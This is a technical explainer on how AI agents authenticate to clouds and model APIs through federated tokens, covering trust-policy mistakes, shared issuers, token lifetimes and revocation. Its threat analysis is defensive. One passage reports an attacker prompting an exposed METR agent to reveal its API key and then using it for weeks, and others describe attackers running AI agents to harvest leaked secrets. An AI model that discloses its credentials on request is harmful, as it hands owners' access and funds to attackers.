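The agent also has to authenticate to the company that hosts its model. During a run, this exchange comes before the storage read, because the code needs a file name from the model before it can fetch the file. The pod can request a second projected token with the audience `model-api`, so that neither the cloud nor the model provider receives a token meant for the other.

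Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes three things that an administrator sets up in Anthropic's console. A federation issuer records who signs the tokens and where Anthropic can find the public keys. A service account is the principal the agent acts as. A federation rule connects the two by specifying the claims a token must have, the service account it maps to, and the scope and lifetime of the resulting credential.

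At run time the agent's code sends Anthropic a request in the format of RFC 7523, an IETF standard for obtaining an access token in return for a signed JWT. With invented identifiers, its body might be:

```json
{
  "grant_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer",
  "assertion": "eyJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiIs...",
  "federation_rule_id": "fdrl_weeklyreport01",
  "organization_id": "4b1d9c02-7e55-4f0a-9a63-2f8e61c7d310",
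  "service_account_id": "svac_reporting01",
  "workspace_id": "wrkspc_sales01"
}
```

The `assertion` field contains the cluster's signed token, shortened here. Anthropic finds the rule from the ID in the request and doesn't search for another that might fit. If every check succeeds, it returns:

```json
{
  "access_token": "sk-ant-oat01-...",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "scope": "workspace:inference"
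}
```

The agent's code attaches this access token to its calls to the model. The rule sets the token's scope. The `workspace:inference` scope covers little more than sending messages to Claude, but an administrator has to select it. The default, `workspace:developer`, gives the same access as an ordinary API key for that workspace, including stored files.

Under the checks in Anthropic's *WIF reference*, the token's issuer must match the registered one exactly, including any trailing slash. The signature must use an asymmetric algorithm, in which a private key signs and a public key verifies. Anthropic rejects HMAC, in which the signer and verifier share a secret that would let the verifier sign tokens too.

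A token that carries a unique identifier (`jti`) also works only once for each issuer by default. Kubernetes tokens carry one, and the kubelet replaces a one-hour token only after about 48 minutes. If the reporting agent's program crashes after ten minutes and restarts in the same pod, the file will still contain the used token. Unless the program saved its access token, it can't authenticate to the model until the kubelet writes a new Kubernetes token. Administrators can turn off the single-use check for an issuer, but this allows replays.

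Anthropic returns the same "Authentication failed" message whichever of these checks a token fails, so that an attacker can't discover the rule by trial and error. The reason appears in the console's authentication history. AWS has separate error codes for an expired token, an invalid one and an issuer it couldn't reach.

OpenAI has the same three parts under other names: an identity provider, a service account mapping and a service account. The request follows a different IETF standard, RFC 8693, which covers token exchange in general. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* calls the incoming token a `subject_token`, where Anthropic calls it an `assertion`. The request names the identity provider and service account but no rule. OpenAI looks for enabled mappings between the two and refuses the exchange unless exactly one matches.

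The permissions on an OpenAI mapping can be narrower than Anthropic's scopes, for instance allowing requests to a model but not access to other parts of the API. If the administrator leaves them blank, the token gets all of the service account's permissions. OpenAI allows at most 50 mappings for each identity provider, so one registration can serve up to 50 agents, each with its own service account.

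OpenAI also accepts SPIRE identities as SVIDs in JWT form if they include an issuer, an issue time and a key ID, none of which the SPIFFE standard requires. It doesn't accept SPIFFE certificates in this exchange. It has a separate exchange for other X.509 certificates, which returns a bearer token that isn't tied to the certificate. The agent must then send both the token and an accepted certificate with each API call.

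OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* describes the equivalent for Azure. A managed identity or a cluster on Azure's Kubernetes service can supply the token. An agent can therefore run in one cloud and call a model elsewhere without storing a key for that model.

### Where the first secret went

An agent that uses an ordinary API key can't do anything until somebody delivers the key to it. Storing the key in a password vault doesn't solve this, because the agent then needs a credential for the vault. Federation appears to avoid the problem because the agent starts without a credential.

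Secrets still exist, but the platform holds them. The API server has the private key that signs tokens, and every kubelet has a credential for requesting them. The kubelet got that credential when its node joined the cluster, through a process that an administrator or cloud provider controls. SPIRE on AWS starts from AWS's own record of which machines it is running. Where no platform can identify a machine, SPIRE can use a join token, a secret that the server creates in advance and accepts only once.

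If a company runs fifty agents in one cluster and each agent needs a separate key for each of three services, the company has to store and replace 150 keys. With federation, it instead has one cluster signing key and one kubelet credential per node, and developers have no keys to paste into configuration files. The remaining secrets are more useful to an attacker, because whoever holds the signing key can pose as any of the fifty agents to all three services.

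Anthropic acknowledges that federated authentication is "only as strong as the upstream identity provider that signs the JWT". Switching from keys to federation still seems a good change for most companies. The people who run a cluster can guard one signing key far more carefully than fifty developers can guard 150 keys, but only if the company treats the cluster as the system that controls access to its cloud.

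Another objection, from Segat, is that an administrator must register each outside issuer by hand, which is impractical for agents that need to deal with organisations they have never met. Segat proposes publishing the list of trustworthy issuers on a distributed ledger, a tamper-evident record shared between organisations. The reporting agent calls the same services every week, so for its owners the manual step is a useful safeguard, but it would be impractical for an agent that negotiates with unfamiliar suppliers.

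### What an attacker gains at each point

An attacker who takes over a node can use its kubelet to obtain tokens for the pods on that node. If the payroll job runs there, the attacker gets its identity too, even if the administrator carefully separated the two accounts. The attacker should not be able to obtain tokens for pods on other nodes. SPIRE sets a similar boundary, because its server sends each helper only the registration entries it is authorised to use. For this reason, a company can keep its most sensitive workloads on dedicated nodes.

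Some people can obtain the agent's identity without breaking into anything. Anyone with permission to create pods in the `reports` namespace can start one under `reporting-agent`, and the API server will sign a token for it. The command `kubectl create token` also requests a token for an account directly. A user with neither a cloud login nor any permission on `sales-exports` may therefore be able to read the bucket through the cluster. A company that connects a cluster to a cloud role should count those cluster permissions as cloud permissions too.

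Theft of the signing key is much worse. The thief can create a token for any service account in the cluster, including one for a pod that never existed, and sign it on their own machine. The cloud verifies the signature with the cluster's public key but doesn't check with the API server that the pod exists. Checks on reuse and maximum lifetime don't help, since the thief can put a new identifier and current times in every forged token. Only conditions that the thief can't satisfy still offer protection. For example, a forged token for the `default` account gets nothing if no role accepts tokens for that account.

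To recover, the administrator has to create a new signing key and withdraw the old public key from the published set. In a planned change, both keys stay published until tokens signed with the old one have expired. After a theft, the administrator has to withdraw the old key immediately, which also invalidates legitimate workloads' tokens until the kubelet obtains new ones. Services may cache the old key. OpenAI stores fetched keys for 600 seconds, so a forged token might still work there for up to ten minutes after the withdrawal. Credentials the thief has already obtained last until they expire or someone revokes them.

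An attacker who can change a company's published public keys may not need its private key. A company that hosts a copy of its key set in a public storage bucket must prevent unauthorized writes to that bucket, because an attacker could add their own public key and sign tokens with the matching private key. Anthropic and OpenAI both let an administrator upload the public keys instead. This removes the risk from the public copy, but the administrator must then update every service by hand when a key changes or leaks.

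Cloud administrators who can edit identity providers and trust policies have an even simpler route. They can register an issuer they control and allow its tokens to obtain the agent's role. Anthropic limits one version of this attack by preventing an administrative access token obtained through federation from creating a rule that grants administrative access, or altering an issuer that such a rule depends on. The token can still create or change rules for ordinary model access.

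The issuer can also fail without an attack. If AWS needs to contact the cluster's discovery endpoint and can't reach it, the exchange fails and agents that are just starting can't get a credential. Agents that already have one can continue until the credential expires. Production work therefore depends on the cluster's public keys being reachable, even though they aren't secret.

The damage also depends on how many other customers use the same issuer. Each EKS cluster has its own issuer. According to AWS's *Understanding token claims*, the tokens that AWS issues to outside services carry an issuer address specific to the customer's account. But Google's metadata server signs tokens for all customers under one issuer name.

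Claude Tag also signs in to a customer's cloud this way. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes Anthropic as the issuer and the customer's cloud role as accepting its tokens, so here the customer's cloud depends on Anthropic rather than the reverse. All customers' tokens come from one issuer, and those meant for AWS share one audience. Another company's token could therefore pass the signature, issuer, audience and expiry checks, and only the subject shows whose agent is calling.

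## Deciding which tokens a role accepts

The cluster signs tokens for the payroll job and the reporting agent with the same key, so both have valid signatures. Only the role's trust policy keeps the payroll job from obtaining the reporting agent's role.

A trust policy is a list of tests joined by "and". With the checks that the cloud's token service makes on every token, the full rule for a token *t* is:

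accept(t) = signature valid ∧ iss(t) = I ∧ sub(t) = S ∧ aud(t) = A ∧ now < exp(t)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the token service refuses a token that fails even one test. The administrator chooses the expected issuer I, subject S and audience A. In AWS, the policy for the reporting agent might be:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:oidc-provider/oidc.cluster-7.example"
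  },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "oidc.cluster-7.example:aud": "cloud-token-service",
      "oidc.cluster-7.example:sub": "system:serviceaccount:reports:reporting-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The `Federated` line selects the registered issuer, and the two lines under `StringEquals` test the audience and the subject. An administrator can list several subjects on the `sub` line. A token needs to match only one of them, so adding a subject widens the policy, whereas adding another test narrows it.

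### Removing one test at a time

| Test left out | Who else can obtain the role |
|---|---|
| Signature | Anyone who can write the right claims into a file |
| Issuer | Anyone who can create a `reporting-agent` account in a `reports` namespace under another issuer the service accepts |
| Subject | Every pod in the cluster |
| Audience | Any service that has received one of the agent's tokens, and anyone who steals a token there |
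| Expiry | Anyone who finds an old token in a log or a backup |

The issuer test matters as soon as a company has two clusters, because a subject identifies a workload only in combination with its issuer. Developers often have wide permissions in a test cluster, and one of them could create the same namespace and account name there as in production. Tokens for that account would then have the subject that the production role expects.

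Without the subject test, the audience test does very little to keep other pods out. Whoever writes a pod's definition chooses the audience of its token, so any pod in the cluster can request a token with the audience `cloud-token-service`. For its model API, Anthropic doesn't let an administrator save a rule that tests only the audience. The rule must also test the subject or another claim, or contain a condition written as an expression.

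### Audience binding

A token meant for service A should fail at service B. Suppose the reporting agent sends its `model-api` token to the model provider, and a thief there copies it. If the thief presents the token to the cloud's token service, the service rejects it because the audience is wrong. If the agent had used one token for both services, the thief could have exchanged it for the cloud role's credentials.

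This protection depends on how narrowly the audience identifies the recipient. AWS's usual audience, `sts.amazonaws.com`, identifies its token service, not a particular role or customer. If two roles accept the reporting agent's subject, a token the agent requested for one also works for the other. A default audience can be worse, because a Kubernetes token issued without a specified audience is normally meant for the cluster's own API server. If a team configures an outside service to accept that token, the service can use it to impersonate the agent to the API server.

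The service that receives a token also has to check its issuer and audience. Most token libraries do this only when a developer configures them to, according to Anthropic's *Identity token reference*. A service that skips the audience check works normally with honest callers, so its owner may not notice until somebody deliberately sends it a token meant for another service.

OAuth access tokens need the same restriction. RFC 8707, an IETF standard on resource indicators, lets a program requesting a token name the service it intends to call. The server that issues the token can then restrict it to that service. Anthropic's *Connect an authorization server* describes a setup with two audiences. Claude presents an identity token whose audience is the customer's authorization server, which issues access tokens for the customer's own services. An optional `resource` field names the service that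 the resulting access token should work for, and Claude sends it only if an administrator has filled it in.

The MCP authorization specification requires the agent's software to name the MCP server in the `resource` field, and requires the server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it. It also bans token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received to another service. The server must obtain a separate token for that service.

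For example, the reporting agent might reach the sales database through an MCP server that accepts database tokens and forwards them. A thief who stole a database token elsewhere could send it to the MCP server, which would carry out the thief's requests. The database's log would show a call from the MCP server's address under the token owner's name, and the database couldn't tell the MCP server's requests from the agent's. The ban on forwarding tokens works only if server developers follow it, because a server that forwards them still works as its users expect.

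Audience binding can't stop someone who obtains a token that was legitimately issued for the right recipient. This becomes a serious problem when one issuer serves many companies.

### One issuer for many customers

If the administrator of the reporting agent's cluster forgets the subject test, the other pods in the cluster can obtain the role, but outsiders can't. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* calls an issuer like the cluster's "private" because its address belongs to one organisation. A shared issuer uses the same address for many organisations, so only other claims in the token distinguish them.

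Claude Tag's issuer is shared. Suppose a retailer wants Claude to read its files in Google Cloud. It creates a workload identity pool that accepts Anthropic's issuer, but leaves out the attribute condition, the optional test that Google applies to a token's claims. An outsider could then sign in as follows:

1. An administrator at another company that uses Claude Tag enters the name of the retailer's provider in that company's own settings. The name contains a project number and the names of the pool and the provider, none of which is a password.
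2. Anthropic's console asks the administrator to tick a box confirming that the provider has a suitable condition. It doesn't check whether this is true.
3. Claude requests access with a token that has the retailer's provider as its audience and the other company's agent as its subject.
4. Google verifies the signature, issuer, audience and expiry, all of which are correct, and returns a credential for that agent.

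Anthropic's *Connect a Google Cloud identity* confirms that without a condition, the agents of every other Claude Tag organisation can authenticate to the pool. They may still be unable to read anything, because in Google Cloud access also depends on the roles that the retailer has granted:

| Who receives the retailer's grant | What the outsider's agent can do |
|---|---|
| One agent, by its full subject | Nothing |
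| All agents with the retailer's organisation ID | Nothing |
| Every identity in the pool | Whatever the grant allows |

In the last row, authenticating is enough to get access, because the grant covers the whole pool. An administrator might choose this grant because it is short and seems to mean "all our agents", which would be true if the pool had the right condition. Authenticating is also enough if the retailer lets every identity in the pool act as a service account. Anthropic recommends a condition on the subject and no pool-wide grants. Either measure would stop this outsider, but the retailer should use both, because whoever adds a grant later may not know that the condition is missing.

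AWS has no such second check, so once the trust policy accepts a token, the caller has all of the role's permissions. Every Claude Tag customer's tokens for AWS have the same audience, so according to Anthropic's *Connect an AWS role*, only the subject condition limits the role to one organisation. To use a role without that condition, an outsider would need to know its identifier, which consists mainly of an account number and a role name.

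A customer that runs its own authorization server has to write the subject test into that server. Anthropic's console probes some kinds of connection during setup, but not this one, so the customer has to test it separately ("Testing that the controls hold" describes how).

Some providers let customers avoid the shared issuer. GitHub's enterprise customers have been able to add their organisation's name to the issuer address since 2022. A role that requires this address rejects other organisations' tokens even if the administrator forgets to restrict the subject.

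### Exact subjects, prefixes and wildcards

An exact subject test accepts one string. A prefix test accepts every string that begins a certain way, and administrators usually write it with a wildcard, `*`, at the end. For the reporting agent, moving the wildcard by a few characters changes the result considerably:

| Subject test | Accounts that pass |
|---|---|
| `system:serviceaccount:reports:reporting-agent` | The reporting agent's account |
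| `system:serviceaccount:reports:reporting-agent*` | Also `reporting-agent-test`, if someone creates it |
| `system:serviceaccount:reports:*` | Every account in the `reports` namespace |
| `system:serviceaccount:reports*` | Also every account in namespaces such as `reports-dev` |
| `*` | Every account in the cluster |

The third pattern has a clear boundary because a namespace's name can't contain a colon. The fourth doesn't, because the name can continue after `reports`. A safe prefix therefore ends with a separator that names can't contain.

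The same mistake on GitHub could let in anyone. GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running a project's build and deployment scripts, and its token subjects begin with `repo:`, followed by the owner and repository names. *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2024) compares `repo:DataDog/*`, which accepts any repository belonging to DataDog, with `repo:DataDog*`. The second pattern also accepts tokens from the repositories of a stranger who registers a longer owner name beginning with `DataDog`.

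Claude Tag's subjects end in `/org/<organisation ID>/agent/<agent ID>`. Neither ID can contain a slash, so a prefix ending in `/agent/` accepts only one organisation's agents. Anthropic warns against placing a wildcard before `/agent/`, because the wildcard could match another organisation's ID. In AWS, wildcards work only under `StringLike`. Under `StringEquals`, AWS treats the asterisk as an ordinary character, so the policy rejects everyone. That mistake is harmless and easy to notice, unlike a pattern that is too wide, which its owner can miss because the right agent still gets in.

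Anthropic recommends exact subjects wherever they are practical, but Claude Tag makes them slightly awkward because the console doesn't display an agent's ID. The administrator learns the full subject from the cloud's logs after the agent first signs in, so the policy has to match a prefix until then. A cautious approach in AWS is to create the role without permissions, let the agent sign in once, replace the prefix with the exact subject from the log, and only then attach the permissions.

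In Google Cloud, an administrator can leave the prefix in the pool's condition and grant roles only to exact subjects, so new agents can authenticate but start with no access. In AWS, if the trust policy uses a prefix, an agent in a channel created later can use the role as soon as someone connects the channel to that role in Claude Tag.

Requiring an exact subject takes no extra work for the reporting agent, because the team chose the account's name in advance. A prefix seems reasonable only if everything that could ever match it should have the same permissions.

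### Surveys of faulty trust policies

Most of the published counts of mistakes concern GitHub Actions rather than agents. GitHub Actions scripts obtain cloud roles through the same token exchange, and have done so long enough for researchers to look for mistakes on a large scale.

For *No keys attached* (2023), researchers at Datadog Security Labs looked for AWS roles that accepted GitHub's tokens without checking their subject. They searched workflow files in public GitHub repositories for AWS role identifiers and collected more than 500, from over 275 AWS accounts. They then ran a GitHub Actions job in their own repository and tried to assume each role with the job's identity token. None of the roles had any reason to accept that repository, so if AWS returned credentials, the role's trust policy was faulty.

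The researchers tested 500 roles, and the article reports only that "a number of" them were vulnerable. Tafani-Dereeper, a Datadog researcher, put the figure at "dozens" in his talk the following year. The sample contained only roles whose identifiers were public, so it can't show how common the problem is across AWS. It does show that strangers could enter real accounts this way, often with extensive permissions, since deployment scripts tend to need them.

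Other teams found the same fault independently. Tinder's *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* reports that a missing subject check was the most common error in its study.

One of the roles that Datadog entered belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS). Its configuration file contained both a subject test and an audience test and looked correct, but each test was under its own `StringEquals` heading. Terraform, which turned the file into cloud settings, kept only the second of two headings with the same name, so it dropped the subject test. Any GitHub user could then read and change private copies of the government's code.

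GDS fixed the policy within 26 hours of the report and found no sign of exploitation in its logs. It said the copies were only a backup, so an attacker couldn't have changed its websites immediately, but might have done so if staff had restored the code from that backup. The team could have found the fault by reading the policy as AWS had stored it, but it would have been hard to spot by reviewing the file.

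For GitHub and more than a dozen other shared issuers, AWS now refuses to create or update a role unless its trust policy tests a claim that distinguishes one customer from another. Datadog's article dates this restriction to June 2025, but Tafani-Dereeper's slides from April 2024 include AWS's error message, so at least part of it is older.

The restriction has three gaps. AWS doesn't apply it to existing roles until somebody edits them. It blocks a subject test that accepts everything but, as Tafani-Dereeper noted, can still allow a loose pattern such as `repo:DataDog*`. It covers only issuers that AWS recognises as shared. The China-region edition of AWS's list doesn't include Anthropic's issuer, so a company connecting Claude Tag shouldn't expect AWS to catch a missing subject test.

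AWS made a similar mistake in its own software. Datadog Security Labs' *Amplified exposure* describes how versions of AWS's Amplify tool from July 2018 to August 2019 created roles that anyone in the world could assume. In that case AWS went further and changed its token service to block outsiders from using the existing roles.

### When a name gets a new owner

An exact subject test can also fail if someone else takes over the name in it. Skverer (2026), in *Sub:jugation*, examined this problem for Astrix, a company that sells tools for managing software identities. Suppose a company deletes its GitHub account `corp-payments` but not the cloud role that accepts tokens from one of its repositories. A stranger can register `corp-payments`, create a repository with the old name and run a script there. GitHub then signs a token with the old subject, and the token passes every test in the trust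 policy.

Skverer first looked at AWS and Azure identities that accepted GitHub's tokens, in cloud accounts that Astrix monitors. He extracted the owner names from their subject tests and checked whether those names were still registered. In AWS policies, 14% of the names were free for anyone to register, compared with 24% in Azure. Each deleted name appeared, on average, in the policies of more than 12 cloud identities. These percentages are shares of names, not roles, and the article doesn't give the number of names. Astrix's customers also may not be typical.

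He then estimated what an outsider could find without access to those accounts. Over six months, he searched public GitHub workflows and confirmed about 10,000 that signed in to one of the three large clouds. An attacker also needs the identifier of the cloud role or account, and about 13% of the workflows displayed it openly:

| Cloud | Workflows found | With the identifier visible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
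| AWS | 3,710 | 814 | 22% |
| Google Cloud | 1,789 | 514 | 29% |
| Azure | 4,794 | 45 | 1% |

About 60 of the owner names Skverer was following disappear each month. He multiplies this by 13% and concludes that eight cloud identities become available to attackers every month. This assumes that owners who delete their accounts publish identifiers as often as everyone else, and that the cloud roles still exist. The article doesn't report an attempt to take over a real role. The result is useful evidence that such openings occur regularly, but eight is a rough estimate.

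To address this, GitHub added permanent numbers to the subject. A subject that began `repo:octocat/my-repo` now begins `repo:octocat@123456/my-repo@456789`, and a new owner of the name `octocat` gets a different number. The new format applies to every repository created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 (GitHub, 2026). Owners of other repositories have to opt in.

This also protects many old trust policies that nobody has updated. A stranger who takes over a deleted name today has to create a new repository, whose subject contains numbers that aren't in the old policy. The protection fails if the stranger recreated the repository before 15 July and so still has the old format, or if the policy uses a loose pattern such as `repo:octocat*`, which matches both formats. The change can also lock out legitimate users, because renaming a repository changes its subject format, and a policy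 that requires an exact match will reject the repository's scripts until an administrator updates the policy.

GitHub's first version of the format, in April 2026, joined the name and number with a hyphen, as in `octocat-123456`. GitHub allows hyphens in names, so an attacker could register an owner called `octocat-123456` and keep the old subject format. If the real `octocat` then opted in to the new format and copied its new subject into a trust policy, the attacker's tokens would have the same subject.

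BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* describes how a researcher reproduced the collision with two test organisations and reported it the next morning. GitHub withdrew the feature about an hour later and eventually replaced the hyphen with `@`, which names can't contain. The feature had been available for roughly a day, and BoostSecurity found no evidence of any attacks.

Some services avoid the ambiguity by comparing separate claims instead of one long string. PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, ignores GitHub's subject claim and checks the owner's numeric ID, which GitHub puts in a separate claim. Since February 2026, AWS trust policies have been able to test additional claims from GitHub, Google, CircleCI and Oracle, according to AWS (2026).

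That doesn't help the reporting agent, whose tokens come from the company's own cluster. The team still has to remove the agent's subject from the trust policy when the agent retires. In Claude Tag, a recreated Slack channel gets an agent with a new ID, so a policy with the old agent's exact subject rejects the new agent's tokens.

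## Short token lifetimes, theft and revocation

A trust policy determines who can obtain a credential, but it does not stop a thief from using a copy of one that the reporting agent obtained properly. Expiry limits how long the thief can use that copy after losing access to the place it came from. A thief who can still read the agent's token file can copy a new token when the first one expires.

### How much a shorter lifetime helps

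Suppose a token lasts L minutes and a thief is equally likely to copy it at any moment of its life. A token copied at age a has L − a minutes left, so it still works t minutes later only if a is less than L − t. The chance of this is:

P(still works after t minutes) = 1 − t/L, for t below L, and 0 after that

| Time between copying and use | L = 5 minutes | L = 10 minutes | L = 60 minutes | L = 24 hours |
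|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0% | 50% | 92% | over 99% |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 0% | 50% | 98% |
| 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |

If a thief needs five minutes to use a stolen token, cutting its lifetime from an hour to half an hour only lowers the chance that it still works from 92% to 83%. A large reduction requires a lifetime close to the thief's delay. The reporting agent can't get a five-minute lifetime, because Kubernetes doesn't issue projected tokens for less than ten minutes and an AWS session lasts at least fifteen.

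The assumption about timing also understates the thief's chances when the thief reads the token from the agent's file. The kubelet replaces a one-hour token after about 48 minutes, so the token in the file always has at least 12 minutes left. A thief who uses it within five minutes therefore always succeeds, and one who waits half an hour succeeds about 63% of the time instead of 50%. But a thief who searches last month's logs or backups will find only expired tokens.

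### Five minutes from search to theft

Attackers can now act within minutes. On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for application secrets and then signed in with those secrets. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reported that in one case, an agent went from searching public code to stealing data from an Azure key vault, a store for keys and passwords, in five minutes.

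The agent recovered from a batch of failed requests in about 28 seconds without human help, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. The article is sponsored, and its author works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average. The sponsored article attributes the theft to ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated attacks, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributed this case only to agentic software in general. Other attacks took longer. Google's researchers saw attackers get from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes, and the FBI reported some intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours.

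The Microsoft case is strong evidence for replacing long-lived secrets, but much weaker evidence for cutting a token's lifetime from an hour to ten minutes. The five minutes began when the agent started searching, and the secret it found was a long-lived one. If a developer had published a one-hour token in that repository and the agent had found it the next day, the token would have been useless however fast the agent worked. Cutting the lifetime to ten minutes helps only when a thief copies a token that is still valid.

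Long-lived secrets often work for years after they leak. GitGuardian retests secrets that it previously found in public and confirmed as valid. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* gives the share still valid as 77% for secrets from 2025, 70% for 2024, 66% for 2023 and 64% for 2022. GitGuardian sells products that address this problem, and its figures cover only secrets that it could find and test.

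In January 2025, nearly 70% of the leaked secrets from 2022 still worked, and a year later 64% did, according to GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). Fewer than one in ten of the remaining secrets stopped working during that year, which suggests that owners who don't revoke a secret soon after it leaks rarely do so later. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of breaking production systems. A credential that expires automatically stops working without anyone having to decide to revoke it.

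One such secret gave access to the Microsoft 365 files of the UK's Planning Inspectorate. It stayed on GitHub for 18 months and still worked when a researcher tried it, according to ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*. The agency fixed the problem within 20 minutes of his report.

Attackers can make heavy use of a stolen key before anyone revokes it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a botnet used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a longer theft from METR, an AI research organisation. An attacker found an exposed dashboard for one of METR's agents, prompted the agent to reveal its API key for a model provider,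 and used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the credits at about $600,000.

### An attacker who still controls the agent

If METR's agent had held a one-hour token instead of a permanent key, the attacker could have gone back to the dashboard every hour and asked for the new one. An attacker who still controls the agent keeps receiving fresh tokens, so expiry doesn't cut off their access until somebody disables the agent's identity or removes the attacker.

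Let D be the time from the start of the attack until the team stops the agent from obtaining new tokens. The attacker's access lasts for D plus the time left on the last token, which is at most the token lifetime L. If D is three weeks, or 30,240 minutes, reducing L from 60 minutes to 10 shortens the attack by at most 50 minutes, so faster detection would help far more.

Short lifetimes still help in two ways. Once the team disables the identity, every copy of its tokens stops working within L minutes, so the team doesn't need to find out how many copies exist or who has them. With permanent keys, the team must identify and revoke each key the attacker may have seen. Short lifetimes also force the attacker to keep returning for new tokens, which means they must maintain their access and gives the team more chances to notice them.

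Expiry doesn't recover data the attacker has already copied or remove new credentials the attacker has created. In an October 2026 attack on customers of ConnectWise, a software company, intruders planted new secrets with expiry dates in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. An attacker who steals a ten-minute token that can create a two-year secret may therefore keep access for two years. The reporting agent's role has no permission to create secrets.

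Claude Tag adds a filter for agents with broader roles, which by default blocks requests to Google Cloud that would create or return credentials. Anthropic's *Limits for federated cloud access* describes this block as best effort and not a replacement for narrow permissions.

### Lifetimes in a chain

The reporting agent exchanges a short-lived identity token for a second short-lived credential, so a team that knows only the token's lifetime will underestimate how long a thief can keep access. If the two lifetimes are independent, a thief can copy the token, exchange it just before it expires, and get a credential with its own full lifetime. In the worst case, the thief has access for the sum of the two lifetimes.

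Claude Tag's identity tokens last 10 minutes, but the AWS sessions it obtains with them always last an hour, so access can continue for up to 70 minutes after Anthropic issues a token. The reporting agent's one-hour Kubernetes token and one-hour AWS session allow up to two hours of access. If the team cut only the Kubernetes token to 10 minutes, the total would still be 70 minutes, 60 of them from the AWS session.

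For its model API, Anthropic ties the second lifetime to the first. Let T be the lifetime that an administrator sets in the federation rule and r the time left on the identity token when the agent's code presents it. The access token then lasts for the lesser of T and 2r, but never less than one minute:

A = max(1 minute, min(T, 2r))

With T at its default of 60 minutes, the results are:

| Identity token's remaining life (r) | Access token's life (A) | How long the access token outlives the identity token |
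|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

Anthropic says the rule is meant to stop the access token from outliving the identity token by more than "a small margin". At the default setting the margin can reach 30 minutes, which is not very small, but it is close to zero if a thief exchanges the identity token just before it expires. The rule also limits the effect of carelessly setting T too high. An administrator may set it to as much as 24 hours, but an agent with a one-hour identity token would still get an access token that lasts at most two hours.

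### When renewal fails

An agent with an expiring credential depends on the service that renews that credential. Anthropic's software libraries first try to renew an access token 120 seconds before it expires. If they can't reach the token service, they continue with the old token. If renewal fails in the last 30 seconds, they raise an error and the agent can't call the model.

A short outage therefore interrupts the agent only if it lasts through the 90 seconds between those two points. Suppose an agent calls the model continuously, its library keeps retrying during those 90 seconds, and the token service goes down for five minutes at a random time. With one-hour tokens, the agent renews about every 58 minutes, so the chance of an interruption is (5 − 1.5)/58, or 6%. With ten-minute tokens, it renews every 8 minutes, and the chance is 3.5/8, or 44%. With five-minute tokens, an interruption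 is certain.

The identity token needs renewing too. If the cluster's API server stops issuing tokens just as the kubelet tries to replace a one-hour token, the agent can keep exchanging the old token for the 12 minutes until it expires. Under Anthropic's rule, though, an exchange in the last few minutes gives a short-lived access token.

If the reporting agent is interrupted, somebody probably has to rerun the Friday job. An interruption would be worse for an agent halfway through a long database migration, so its owners might reasonably accept one-hour tokens. They should be more reluctant to keep a permanent API key as a fallback, because Anthropic's libraries use an API key instead of federation if they find both. The agent would then silently use the permanent key as its normal credential.

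### Revoking credentials that are already out

Revocation means ending a credential before it expires. It is difficult for JWTs because a service validates them without contacting the issuer about each one, so it can't tell if the issuer has revoked one.

Kasselman and colleagues present short token lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. IDPro, an association of identity professionals, considers real-time revocation based on risk ideal, and says organisations without it need to choose token lifetimes carefully.

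A service can also use OAuth token introspection, which means checking each token it receives with the authorization server. The response includes whether the token is still active, so revocation can take effect at the next request. But the service must either make an extra call for every request or cache responses and accept some delay in revocation. It also can't check uncached tokens while the authorization server is down.

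Claude Tag's identity tokens last ten minutes, and Anthropic can't revoke them early. When an administrator removes a gateway (a customer's own server that checks these tokens), Claude stops using it immediately. If the administrator removes a cloud role or an authorization server, Claude stops using it within about a minute. These removals don't invalidate stolen tokens. A thief with a token issued just before a cloud role was removed could still exchange it in AWS for a one-hour session up to ten minutes later, unless the customer also changes the role in AWS.

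The three large cloud providers check permissions on each request, so a customer can block a stolen token by changing the permissions behind it. In AWS, an administrator can attach a rule to the role that denies every request from sessions issued before a chosen time. This blocks both the thief and the legitimate agent. Claude requests a new session when AWS refuses one, so the legitimate agent should recover quickly, but so would an attacker who can still obtain identity tokens.

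For the reporting agent, a sensible order in AWS would be:

1. Remove the agent's subject from the trust policy, so that nobody can start a new session.
2. Deny all sessions issued before now, which stops the ones that already exist.
3. Stop the pod, and find out how the attacker got in.
4. Restore the subject only after closing that route.

If the team took only the first step, the attacker could keep access for up to an hour. If it took only the second, an attacker who still controlled the agent would regain access within seconds. The Google Cloud equivalent of the second step is to remove the identity's grants on the bucket and the table. These changes can take minutes to reach every part of a cloud, and "Testing that the controls hold" explains how to time them.

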